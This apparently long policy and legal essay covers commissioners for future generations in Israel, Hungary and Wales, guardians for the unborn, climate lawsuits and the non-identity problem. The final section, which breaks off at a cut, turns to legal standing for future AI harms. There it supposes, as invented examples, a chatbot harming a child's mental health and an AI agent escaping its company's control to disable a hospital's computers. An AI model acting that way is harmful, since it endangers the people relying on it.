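Israel created an office of commissioner for future generations in 2001, Hungary in 2007 and Wales in 2015. A commissioner should speak while a parliament is still debating a bill or a government is still deciding whether to build a road. By contrast, lawyers first negotiated for Roundup's future victims more than 45 years after Monsanto began selling the weedkiller.

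These commissioners speak mainly for future victims who are unborn or have had no contact with the source of the harm. A government planning a road needs nothing from the people who will live beside it in 2060. A commissioner therefore lacks the leverage of a future claims representative and has only the powers the law gives.

### Israel: time to comment

Yosef Lapid, a member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, proposed the Israeli office in 2000, and the Knesset passed the law in March 2001. The law's sponsors argued that politicians tend to solve their voters' current problems and leave later ones to another government. One of their examples was the Millennium Bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that planning years earlier might have prevented.

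The Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016) described its powers in a booklet that went online long after the office had closed. The commissioner could take up almost any subject, from health to technology. The main clauses were:

- **Clause 32:** He could give opinions on bills and regulations, write reports on subjects he chose and advise Knesset members.
- **Clause 34:** The Knesset's staff had to send him every bill. Committee chairs had to invite him to debates on the bills he picked out, and allow reasonable time for him to collect data and prepare an opinion. A summary of his opinion then went to the full Knesset with the bill.
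- **Clause 35:** He could demand information from any body that the state auditor could inspect. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety.
- **Clauses 36 to 41:** The Speaker appointed him for five years, with the possibility of another term, from a shortlist drawn up by three Knesset members and three academics.
- **Clause 46:** The Speaker could remove him only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction.

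These clauses did not let the commissioner block a bill. But the World Future Council, a foundation that campaigns for such offices, argues that he had an informal veto, according to the NCSDs directory entry *National Commission for Future Generations*. The right to time probably explains this. A committee in a hurry could agree changes with him beforehand, and he then did not need to submit an opinion. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues point out in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* that few other offices of this kind take part while legislators are drafting and adopting a law. Most contribute before or after.

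Israel's first and only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, was a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee. After bad forecasts left the country's pension funds in deficit, he sat on the committee that drew up a mandatory pension law. Much of the other work described in the office's own booklet consists of proposals, such as a law requiring the government to assess the environmental effects of certain trade agreements before signing them. The booklet gives no count of the bills that changed because of him.

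The Knesset never appointed a second commissioner. Averchenkova and colleagues date the end of the office to 2005, but the book chapter *Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021) gives 2006, which fits a five-year term better. According to the archive of FDSD, a British democracy and sustainability group, Knesset members objected to the cost and felt that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One complained that it had not separated providing facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Limits on removing the commissioner did not protect the office, because its opponents only had to wait for his term to end.

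### Hungary: from commissioner to deputy

The Hungarian office began as a campaign by the environmental group Védegylet (Protect the Future), which in 2000 published a draft bill by László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court. No party took it up, so the group and its allies ran a "shadow" ombudsman that worked under the draft's rules, took on cases and published annual reports. Two attempts to bring the bill to parliament failed, according to Debisso and Szabó's *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (2021). Sólyom became president of Hungary in 2005, and in 2007 parliament voted almost unanimously to create the office by amending the law on ombudsmen.

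In May 2008 Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, for six years. He had about 40 staff by the end of that year, according to CONVERGE, a European research project. Johnson and Asquith, who interviewed him in 2010, wrote that his mission included enforcing environmental law. Averchenkova and colleagues credit the Israeli and Hungarian offices with "hard powers", including a right to take legal action and a suspensive veto, which is a power to delay a decision. The Israeli law contains no formal veto, so the description fits Hungary better.

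Hungary's new constitution took effect on January 1, 2012, less than four years into Fülöp's term. It merged the separate ombudsmen's offices into one, under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The official for future generations became one of the commissioner's two deputies, though he may still use the title of ombudsman.

The deputy still has a broad remit, because the constitution requires him to protect the interests of future generations. He can investigate threats to those interests before they harm anyone, examine decisions at an early stage and propose new laws. But he needs the commissioner's approval for some measures and can apply to the Constitutional Court only through the commissioner. Under the Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011* (2011), if the deputy proposes an investigation or a court application, the commissioner must go ahead with it or explain the refusal in the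 annual report to parliament.

Debisso and Szabó think the merged office has considerable advantages, and they cite its response to a water dispute in the town of Ózd. In the summer of 2013 the town shut off public water taps because some poor families owed it money. The commissioner and the deputy issued a joint report arguing that everyone has a right to a minimum amount of drinking water, regardless of what they can pay, and that water policy must protect both present and future generations. In a separate decision in 2020, the Constitutional Court accepted that a right to water could be part of protecting future generations.

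The example shows little about protecting people not yet born, because the families in Ózd were alive and could complain, and an ordinary ombudsman could have taken their case. Debisso advised the justice ministry and Szabó sat on the Constitutional Court when they wrote the article, so neither assessed the new arrangement as an outsider. Sólyom had named independence as one of three vital features of the office, and a deputy whose superior can refuse to go to court is less independent.

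### Wales: advice that public bodies must answer

The Welsh commissioner is part of a larger scheme. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), explains that the 2015 Act gives public bodies a set of well-being goals and five "ways of working" toward them. These include long-term thinking and preventing problems before they occur. The duties apply to ministers, councils, health boards and many other bodies. The main clauses on the commissioner are:

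- **Section 18:** The commissioner promotes sustainable development and encourages public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do.
- **Section 20:** The commissioner can review a public body and make recommendations. The body must supply evidence and publish a response, with reasons if it rejects a recommendation. It does not have to comply.
- **Section 23:** The commissioner publishes a report on progress before each Senedd election.

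Derek Walker, the commissioner since 2023, described his post to legislators as "the weakest type of Commissioner role". *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's review of the Act's first ten years, quotes him. Other Welsh commissioners can enforce legal standards or defend the rights of a particular group.

In the best-known intervention, Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that a planned 22.5-kilometer, £1.4 billion extension of the M4 motorway around Newport was incompatible with the Act. She wanted the money spent on public transport because a quarter of Welsh families had no car. In 2019 the government dropped the road, and the First Minister publicly confirmed that the Act had been instrumental in the decision.

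This is good evidence that the Act mattered, but the road would also have been expensive and harmful to the environment, so the government might have rejected it anyway. Howe herself was among the witnesses who told the Senedd committee that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision. The 2019 decision may not be final. In October 2026, ahead of a new announcement about the M4, Future Generations Cymru published *Don't take Wales backwards, warns Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker*.

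Howe twice used the power to review public bodies. In a written answer, the Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), a Welsh Government minister credited the reviews with an internal reform plan and with contributing to a 2023 law on responsible public purchasing. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. Future Generations Cymru, the commissioner's office, now lists a third review, of an energy project, in *Section 20 Review* (2026).

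Citizens have no general right to enforce the Act. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible until 2026, called this an "intentional policy choice". In an early case over a school closure in Neath Port Talbot, a High Court judge refused to let a challenge based on the Act go ahead because she regarded its duties as broad aspirations that individuals could not enforce. Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision.

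Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, thinks two of the duties on public bodies might still be enforceable, the duty to take account of the five ways of working and the duty to take account of ministers' guidance. Both concern procedure, so even a successful case might only make a council reconsider a road, which it could then approve again.

Walker has also addressed AI, an area of focus in his office's strategy. The clearest example is Future Generations Cymru's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, from November 2026. He has no power to impose this pause.

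### What the official reviews found in Wales

Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet its seven goals, although public bodies were getting better at applying the Act. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, reached a similar view in April 2025. He found that the Act was influencing conversations and longer-term planning but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", and that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought.

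The committee reported in March 2026 that progress was mixed. Few of the nearly 350 citizens who took part in its inquiry had known much about the Act. They liked its aims once they heard about them, but many said public bodies ignored their views on housing and local services. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the language of the Act while making decisions that undermine it.

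The government's rejection of two recommendations shows how limited the office's powers are. Walker asked the government to reserve a growing share of its budget for preventing problems, and Crompton wanted it to find further ways to encourage such spending. The government argued that reserving money would leave public bodies less freedom to manage their own budgets. Although prevention is one of the Act's five ways of working, neither official could take the matter further.

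Nobody has measured how much difference the Act has made. Crompton's office had not assessed the Act's value for money and thought that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible. By the end of 2025 the government had only outlined how it might evaluate the Act. There is also no way to observe what would have happened in Wales without it.

Most of the favorable evidence comes from people who deal with the office. Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that 86 percent of people in its stakeholder survey had a positive impression of the office. Averchenkova's team relied partly on interviews with people close to the commissioners, one of whom said the effects took at least eight years to become measurable. Stakeholders also told the committee that the office was good value. Its budget is about £1.6 million, and the public sector it advises spends almost £30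 billion, so the office costs about five pence for every £1,000 of that spending.

Witnesses disagreed on whether the commissioner should have stronger powers. Several public bodies feared that such powers would make them worry about compliance and stop cooperating. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. It also wanted the Senedd to take over appointing and funding the commissioner, because ministers who control the budget could put pressure on the office. New accounting rules had already stopped Walker from saving money for reviews.

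### Why the Welsh office survived

The academics Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop warned the committee that the Israeli commissioner's power to delay legislation led to the office's closure. Averchenkova and colleagues make a similar point about Hungary. On this view, offices that can delay or block decisions make enemies and do not last as long as advisory ones.

| Office | Strongest power | What happened |
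|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001–2006 | Time to prepare an opinion on a bill | Closed after one term |
| Hungary, 2008–2011 | Holding up decisions and taking legal action | Reduced to a deputy ombudsman |
| Wales, since 2016 | Reviews that public bodies must answer | Still working |

Israel fits this explanation well, since members of the Knesset complained about interference, although they also complained about the cost. Hungary fits it less well. Before 2012, Hungary had four separate commissioners, including one for privacy and one for minorities, according to the Hungarian Parliament. The reform ended all four separate offices, so it is hard to attribute it to the powers of any one commissioner.

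Michael Rose, a political scientist, reviewed offices of this kind in 2024 and counted the Welsh commissioner as the only one in operation with hard powers, because public bodies must respond to the commissioner's reviews. By his definition, Wales is an exception to the pattern that offices with hard powers tend not to survive, and the pattern holds only if "hard" means being able to delay or stop something.

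Changes of government explain the three cases about as well as the power to delay decisions does. The party that Lapid had led won no seats in Israel's 2006 election. Sólyom left the Hungarian presidency in 2010, the year a new government with a two-thirds majority took office and began writing the new constitution. In Wales, Labour led every government from the Act's passage until May 2026. The Israeli and Hungarian offices, which could delay decisions, had therefore also lost their political patrons, and three cases are too few to separate the two causes.

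Some of the people Averchenkova's team interviewed credited the Welsh office's survival to its basis in law, and others stressed support from several parties. Neither factor is enough by itself, since Israel and Hungary had founding laws too, and the Hungarian parliament had passed its law almost unanimously.

An office's survival may also depend on whom it antagonizes. Shoham delayed the same Knesset members who would decide whether to keep his post. The Welsh commissioner deals mostly with councils, health boards and other bodies that cannot abolish the office. However, Howe reviewed the Welsh Government in 2022, and ministers still fund the office.

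The Welsh office had its first change of governing party in May 2026, when Rhun ap Iorwerth of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, became First Minister. That month, *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026) urged the new government to resist short-term fixes. Walker's term as commissioner runs until 2030, so how the government treats his budget and the M4 will show more about the office's security than its first ten years do.

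### Can anyone speak for the unborn?

The basic argument for these offices is that politicians face voters every few years, while the costs of pollution, debt or neglected pensions may arrive decades later and fall on people who had no vote. Sólyom compared the commissioner to a guardian, since the unborn, like small children, cannot defend their own rights. *Models for Protecting the Environment for Future Generations* (2008), by the Science and Environmental Health Network and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, distinguishes guardians, who act in a particular lawsuit or negotiation, from commissioners, who review laws and policies generally. Courts have occasionally allowed guardians to act for the unborn.

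Tung called the future claims representative an agent without a principal, and the description fits a commissioner even better. Future victims who have already been exposed will eventually fall ill and can then challenge a bad settlement, as the two Vietnam veterans did. People not yet born can't instruct or dismiss a commissioner, and they will disagree with each other about what they wanted. Defenders answer that a commissioner doesn't need to know their tastes, because everyone will need clean air, food and water. That argument is convincing for a poisoned river but less so for the M4 relief road, since people in 2060 might be glad of the public transport or wish they had the road.

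The Knesset member's complaint about moral judgments is the main democratic objection. A commissioner with power over laws takes some of that power from living voters and their representatives, and nobody can check whether the unborn would agree with the commissioner's opinions. An official who only advises avoids most of this problem, because elected politicians still decide. The objection grows with the office's power, so an office strong enough to change decisions is also the hardest to justify to voters.

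Supporters also reply that present voters already bind future people, for instance by letting the climate warm, so doing nothing is not neutral. They add that living voters seem to want such offices. In a 2024 survey of six countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States, more than 75 percent of respondents supported institutions for future generations. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people give up nothing by answering a survey, and their support may fall once an office stops something they want.

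Ordinary citizens could also help represent future generations. In Japanese experiments, people who discussed policy while imagining themselves as members of a future generation were more willing to back long-term measures. The political scientist Graham Smith suggests involving randomly chosen citizens in the work of these offices. This would give a commissioner's opinions more public backing, but it would not show what future generations want.

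### A chamber for future generations

Tyler John and William MacAskill would go much further. Both are philosophers associated with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), they proposed government research institutes devoted to the long term, formal assessments of how new laws would affect later generations, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber to represent future people. The chamber would make laws with the existing parliament, as a senate representing regions does in a federal country.

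Such a chamber could vote bills down, a much stronger power than Shoham's right to time. Averchenkova and colleagues note that even reserving some seats in parliament for future generations, a milder idea, remains untested apart from symbolic gestures. In 2026 the future generations commissioner at Amsterdam's university hospital gave members of a Dutch parliamentary committee a miniature chair to represent such a seat. Nobody has settled who would choose the chamber's members, and whoever chose them would gain a great deal of power over living voters.

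John and MacAskill's other proposals avoid this problem and have closer precedents. In Israel, the Knesset received a summary of the commissioner's opinion with the bill, which is similar to a formal assessment of the bill's effects on later generations. Such an assessment can be wrong or ignored, but it puts the likely harm on record before the vote.

### The United Nations

Malta proposed a UN guardian for future generations in 1992, before the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but governments did not create one. In 2013 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon praised the work of eight national institutions, including Israel's office, which had closed about seven years earlier, and Hungary's, which had lost its independence in 2012.

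His successor, António Guterres, proposed the special envoy for future generations that Wilson and Ware support. In September 2024 governments adopted the non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, in which they took note of the proposal but did not agree to create the post. The next month, a senior UN official reportedly said that Guterres intended to go ahead anyway.

In June 2026 Averchenkova and colleagues described interest within the UN system in supporting offices for future generations. They named a group of countries led by Jamaica and the Netherlands, the team carrying out the wider agreement that governments adopted alongside the declaration, and the UN Futures Lab, which promotes long-term planning. They did not list an envoy. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the next Secretary-General will probably decide whether to appoint one.

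## Lawsuits brought for people not yet born

Courts were appointing people to represent the unborn in property disputes long before any parliament had a commissioner for future generations. Suppose a woman leaves her house in trust to her son for his lifetime, and after that to his children. The son is 30, has no children, and asks a court to end the trust so that he can sell the house and spend the money. He should not represent his future children in the case, because he would gain from the loss of their inheritance.

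Under section 373.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure (FindLaw, *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*), a court hearing a property case may appoint a guardian ad litem to represent people who may have an interest in the property but are unknown, not yet identified or "not in being". With the court's approval, the guardian can settle the case and give up the unborn people's claims, and the judgment then binds them. The court sets the guardian's fee and orders it paid from the property or by the person who brought the case.

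The state's inheritance law has a similar rule, which Public.Law's *Probate Code section 1003* reproduces. If nobody else would adequately represent an unborn beneficiary, the judge can appoint a guardian without waiting for a request. One guardian can act for several people only if their interests do not conflict.

The arrangement works because most of the hard questions already have answers. The trust document defines who the unborn people are, so nobody has to decide whether to count those alive in 2060 or in 2260. The house has a price, and part of it can pay the guardian. The son is asking the court to act, so the guardian doesn't have to show that an injury is imminent. The son also needs a judgment that binds his children, since few buyers would pay full price for a house that somebody might reclaim in thirty years. This gives the guardian the same kind of leverage over him that a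 future claims representative has over a bankrupt company.

### A court-appointed guardian for future generations

Legal Planet's *Appointing Guardians to Represent Future Generations*, a post on an environmental law blog, suggests that section 373.5 might extend to climate cases. The wording covers any property, and people alive in 2100 will have an interest in coastal land that the sea may submerge. Courts use the section only when present and future beneficiaries have conflicting interests, which is arguably true of climate policy. The post concedes that this reading may stretch the statute too far.

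The philosopher Kristian Ekeli would instead change the law to let national and international courts appoint guardians for future generations. When a dispute arose that a court could settle by applying the law, people who care about posterity would apply for a guardian, who would then have standing. Ekeli justifies this by the principle of liberty. In its familiar form, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, the principle lets a state restrict people's freedom to stop them from harming others.

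Ekeli acknowledges that near and distant generations are hard to represent together. If a government plans a nuclear waste store that will stay sealed for 300 years, people living in 2100 might prefer a cheap one and people living in 2400 a deep one, and a single guardian could not argue for both. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, raises the related question of how many parliamentary representatives people who don't exist yet should have.

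Someone must also choose the guardian. A mining company could sponsor an applicant who believes future generations would prefer wealth to forests, and the judge would have to decide whether that applicant cares about those generations in the right way.

It is also unclear whether a settlement should bind the people it concerns. A binding settlement could let one weak guardian sign away the claims of millions, as the lawyers for the Vietnam veterans nearly did in 1984, but a government or company gains little from a non-binding one. Ekeli's guardian would also depend on existing laws, because going to court helps only if the judge can find a legal duty that somebody has broken.

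### Oposa v. Factoran

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, suing through their parents, asked a court to order the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to cancel every logging license in the country and issue no more. They said they represented their own generation and "generations yet unborn". The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it on July 30, 1993. It held that the children could sue for themselves and for later generations, because each generation is responsible to the next for the state of nature. The Philippine constitution protects the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology", and the justices thought this right was so basic that it did not need to be written down.

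The Oposa ruling became famous abroad, but it didn't cancel any licenses. The Supreme Court only sent the case back to the trial court, where it went no further. In *Artificial Judicial Environmental Activism*, Gatmaytan-Magno examined four later rulings by the same court and concluded that Oposa was an exception for a court that otherwise showed little sensitivity to the environment.

In 2010 the Supreme Court adopted procedural rules that let any Filipino citizen sue under environmental law on behalf of others, including the unborn. The same critic, writing as Gatmaytan (2015), argues in *The end of cute* that the rules show that naming the unborn is pointless. Only a living person can file the suit, every living citizen can already do so, and the judge will decide the case the same way whoever the plaintiff claims to represent. The court reasoned similarly in a 2015 ruling on a case brought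 in the name of whales and dolphins threatened by oil exploration. It did not decide whether animals could sue, because any citizen could sue as a steward of nature.

Gatmaytan allows that naming the unborn would make a difference in one case, if their interests led the plaintiffs to ask for more, such as protection that lasts beyond the plaintiffs' own lifetimes. The Oposa children did not ask for that.

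### The German climate order

Germany's 2019 climate law set yearly limits on emissions until 2030 and aimed for climate neutrality by 2050, but it had little detail on the years in between. A group of mostly young people challenged it, including the young climate activist Luisa Neubauer and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal. On March 24, 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law was partly unconstitutional.

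Suppose a hypothetical country can emit only 100 more units of carbon dioxide, and its law allows 90 of them by 2030. That leaves 10 for everyone after that. Heating, travel and most work would still cause emissions, so the government would have to restrict them severely and quickly. The court found that generous limits before 2030 already had an "advance interference-like effect" on people's later freedom.

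The complainants could expect to be alive in the 2030s, so the freedom at stake was their own. The title of Gallarati's article, *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, describes this kind of right well. According to *Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen, 2025), the court held that unborn people do not have individual rights as living people do, but that the state still has an objective duty toward them. The government must respect such a duty even though no unborn person can enforce it.

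Of the four rulings, this one had the clearest practical effect. Within months the German parliament raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55 percent to 65 percent and moved the deadline for climate neutrality up to 2045. But in 2022 the court rejected eleven similar complaints against individual German states, because federal law had not given those states emissions limits of their own.

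*Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*, Ole Pedersen and Katalin Sulyok's introduction to a journal's special issue, argues against Gatmaytan's view that the unborn make no difference. Pedersen and Sulyok think courts have used the idea of future generations to justify new kinds of duties that they could not have reached without it. The German case supports them only in part. The clause on future generations in the German constitution probably helped the judges treat the timing of emissions cuts as a legal question. But a complainant who was 18 in 2021 will be 47 in 2050, and the court might have reached the same result from her rights alone.

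### Juliana v. United States

In 2015 twenty-one Americans aged 8 to 19 sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels despite knowing the dangers. They asked the court to order a national plan to phase out emissions. They also named future generations as a plaintiff, with the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian. This was close to Ekeli's model, except that the plaintiffs chose the guardian.

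A federal plaintiff has to show an injury, a defendant who caused it and a remedy a court can order. In January 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of the young people had already been hurt, including one who had repeatedly fled his home because of floods. Two of the three judges still dismissed the case, because they thought a court could not design and supervise the country's energy policy. They did not rule on whether Hansen could represent the unborn. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, arguing that the Constitution bars the government from letting the nation be destroyed. The plaintiffs tried again with a narrower request, but the appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025.

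A rule granting standing to future generations would not have changed the outcome of this case. The living plaintiffs had real injuries but lost because of the remedy they sought, and the suit sought the same remedy for the unborn.

Our Children's Trust, the group behind Juliana, has supported a series of cases that rely on the public trust doctrine. Under this doctrine, a government holds certain resources, traditionally waterways, as a trustee for the public. Its appeal is that, as in a family trust, the trustee has a duty to the beneficiaries without anyone needing to identify each of them. But Koistinen found that American courts have mostly refused to extend the doctrine to the atmosphere unless a legislature or a higher court does so first. Alaska's Supreme Court called it "perverse public policy" to deny people standing merely because an injury is widespread, but still dismissed the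 young plaintiffs' case, leaving the matter to politicians.

Plaintiffs do better where existing law already supports their claims. Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment, and in 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled for 16 young people, striking down a law that had stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews.

### KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland

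In the leading European case, an association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, sued Switzerland together with four individual women. They argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women and that the country was doing too little about climate change. On April 9, 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held that gaps in Switzerland's climate law violated the right to respect for private and family life.

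The court turned away the four women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it agreed to hear their association's case. The European Convention on Human Rights does not let people sue purely in the public interest, but the judges recognized that climate change called for a "special approach to victim status" because it harms whole populations. An association can now sue if it was lawfully set up to defend people against climate threats and genuinely represents them. It need not prove that any of its members could have sued alone.

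The unborn did not gain standing in this way, because the court held that Convention rights belong only to "those individuals currently alive" under a state's jurisdiction. But it noted that the people who will suffer most from climate change are at a "distinct representational disadvantage", and it required states to set intermediate targets partly so that later generations would not bear a disproportionate burden.

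In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises the court's judgments, kept the case open and asked for more information.

The German and European courts disagreed about who could bring such a case. The German court admitted individuals and rejected two environmental associations, while the European court, in the Swiss case, admitted an association and rejected individuals. Young claimants could also fail. On the day of the Swiss ruling, the European court dismissed a case by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other states, partly because they had not tried the Portuguese courts first.

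### How far the successes depend on the living

Koistinen collected 83 climate cases, decided by March 2025, in which the plaintiffs or the court mentioned future generations. They came from 24 countries and three international bodies. Plaintiffs claimed rights for future generations in 30 of the cases, and courts used the language of rights in 21. At least seven cases failed because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

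Some of those 21 rulings went further than the German one. Colombia's Supreme Court recognized the rights of the unborn in 2018, in a case young people brought over the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. It protected those rights mainly by declaring the Colombian Amazon a holder of rights. Panama's Supreme Court held in a case about a mining contract that future generations' rights to life, health and a decent environment outweighed economic rights, including those of investors. But living people brought both cases, and they had their own reasons to want the forest protected and the mine closed.

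Children usually stand in for people not yet born in these lawsuits. Aoife Nolan's article *Children and Future Generations' Rights before the Courts* covers a South Korean case brought by 19 teenagers. In August 2024 the country's Constitutional Court found fault with a climate law that set no targets for 2031 to 2049. The teenagers will be adults in those years, so the court, like the German one, could rely on their own rights.

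A child is an imperfect representative of someone born in 2150. The blog version of Koistinen's study, also called *Litigating for the future*, warns that they may share few interests and can even have conflicting ones. A ten-year-old will be 34 in 2050 and could benefit from a policy that shifts burdens to the next century. Treating children as symbols of the future may also distract courts from what children need now. Only 15 of the 80 cases in that version explicitly cited children's rights, although references to children and grandchildren were very common.

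A living person's rights can sometimes include an interest in later generations. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee upheld a complaint by Daniel Billy and other Torres Strait Islanders, whose low-lying islands belong to Australia. It found that Australia's failure to protect the islands had denied them the ability to "transmit to their children and future generations their culture and traditions". This gives the islanders' descendants some protection, as long as someone alive wants to pass the culture on.

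In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice described present generations as trustees for those to come and told states to consider future people's interests when carrying out their climate obligations. But it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing duties and did not give the unborn a claim of their own. Pinto e Netto, in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, thinks scholars have paid too little attention to what recognizing such rights now would mean for standing and remedies. The court's approach avoids these questions, but it leaves enforcement to states and living plaintiffs.

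### What legal academics think

Legal scholars are more open to lawsuits on behalf of people not yet born than judges have been. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 legal academics, mostly professors, at leading universities in English-speaking and common-law countries. They asked whether existing law offered a reasonable basis for giving various groups standing in at least some cases. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* reports the share of respondents who said yes for each group.

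| Group | Reasonable basis for standing |
|---|---|
| People inside the country | 99% |
| People outside the country | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
| Non-human animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

A reasonable basis is a low standard, since most respondents also saw one for animals, whose claims courts generally reject. The figures therefore measure whether a lawyer could make a respectable argument more than whether it would win. The sample was also uneven in region and politics. According to Riley Harris's summary of the study, 9.3 percent of participants were from Asia and 5.2 percent from Africa. About 80 percent of all participants were at least somewhat liberal. Judges in the Philippines and Pakistan have been among the most receptive to claims for future generations, so a sample with more Asian academics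 might have given different answers.

Harris also writes that no country explicitly allows future generations to sue, while the Environmental Law Institute lists Oposa among a handful of rulings that granted them standing. The two statements are compatible if standing means that living children may sue on behalf of later generations as well as themselves.

The survey also asked the academics to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects different groups and how much it should. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martinez and Winter, 2022) reports that they wanted two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought those people have now. More than 1,000 American adults who were not legal experts also wanted much more protection for this group. Among the academics, 74.5 percent agreed that law can predictably influence the world more than 100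 years ahead, and 40.9 percent said the same of 1,000 years. They were more confident about climate change (84 percent) than about artificial intelligence (56 percent).

### The non-identity problem

Even with standing, an unborn future victim might not have a complaint. This difficulty is known as the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Bertram (2022) calls it thorny in *'For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow'*, a comparison of ten climate lawsuits.

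Suppose that in 2026 a government has to choose between coal plants and wind farms, and it chooses coal. Ana is born in 2061 in a city that now floods every few years. She has lost her home twice, but she is glad to be alive. If the government had chosen wind, her grandparents would have taken jobs in different towns and probably never met. Even if they had met, they would have conceived a child at another moment, from a different egg and sperm. Ana would not exist, and by 2061 the city would be full of other people. The argument then runs:

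1. A choice harms a person only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If the government had not chosen coal, Ana would never have existed.
3. Her life is worth living, so the choice did not make her worse off.
4. The choice therefore did not harm Ana, or anyone else who owes their existence to it.

Most people feel that the government still did something wrong. But if it harmed nobody in the flooded city, it is hard to say who could sue. Ekeli's guardians face the same difficulty if they are appointed to prevent harm to others.

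American courts have faced a narrow version of the problem in "wrongful life" suits, in which a disabled child sues a doctor whose careless advice led the parents to have the child. Most courts reject the claim, partly because they cannot compare an impaired life with never having been born.

Koistinen reports that some critics attack the second step, arguing that the problem exaggerates how much climate policy affects who is born, since countless other things also affect it. That is a good answer for a minor regulation but a weaker one for a decision that reshapes a whole economy. The argument behind the problem requires only that the decision be one of the things without which Ana would not exist.

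Other critics reject the first step, because an act can wrong people without making them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still violated his rights. On this view, Ana has a right to a safe home from the day she is born, and a government that knowingly made this impossible has wronged her. A defender of the argument can reply that Ana would gladly give up this right in exchange for existing. But nobody asked her, and she can be glad to be alive without forgiving the government for the flood.

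Parfit looked for a principle that does not need a victim. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, the worse outcome is the one in which people have worse lives. By this principle the coal plants are the worse choice, even though Ana cannot complain about them. This is a sensible rule for a parliament or a commissioner, but a court normally needs a plaintiff who has been harmed. The German court's objective duty is closer to Parfit's principle, because the state can breach it without making any particular person worse off.

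Property law avoids the problem by giving rights to whoever fits a description. Selling the house in the woman's trust might change whom her son marries and therefore which children he has. Those children would still be entitled to their share, because the trust promises it to his children, whoever they are. Human rights law has more trouble because, as Koistinen explains, it usually requires a particular person with a particular injury.

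The problem does not arise for the worker who breathed asbestos in 1965, because he was already alive and would have been the same man with healthier lungs without the dust. The same is true of the Vietnam veterans and most Roundup users. It is also true of a future victim without contact, such as the electrician who drills into the ceiling in 1990, because he was alive before anyone could have warned him.

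For the child born in 1991 who goes to school under that ceiling, the answer depends on how much the choice of building material changed other people's lives. Using a different board would hardly have affected which couples met or when they had children, so the child would very probably have been born anyway and had a safer classroom.

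## People harmed later by AI: what the courts offer now

The choices AI companies make in 2026 could produce the same three groups of future victims as asbestos did. An exposed future victim might be a nine-year-old girl who talks to a chatbot every evening and whose doctors conclude in 2041 that it damaged her mental health. A future victim without contact might be a man who dies in 2030 when an AI agent that nobody has released yet disables his hospital's computers. An unborn future victim might be a boy born in 2045 in a town still suffering from an AI disaster that today's choices made possible.

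All three are invented. It isn't known whether chatbots cause illnesses that appear years later, or how likely a disaster is.

### When a risk counts as an injury

The Supreme Court largely keeps people out of federal court until they have been harmed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications, because they feared it would pick up their own calls with people abroad. The Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. A threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on guesses about what officials and judges would do. Some had paid to travel abroad instead of telephoning, but the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

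The man who will die in 2030 has a weaker case in 2026 than they did because his death depends on events that have not yet happened. A company must build the agent and then release it or lose control of it, and the agent must reach his hospital and fail there while he is a patient.

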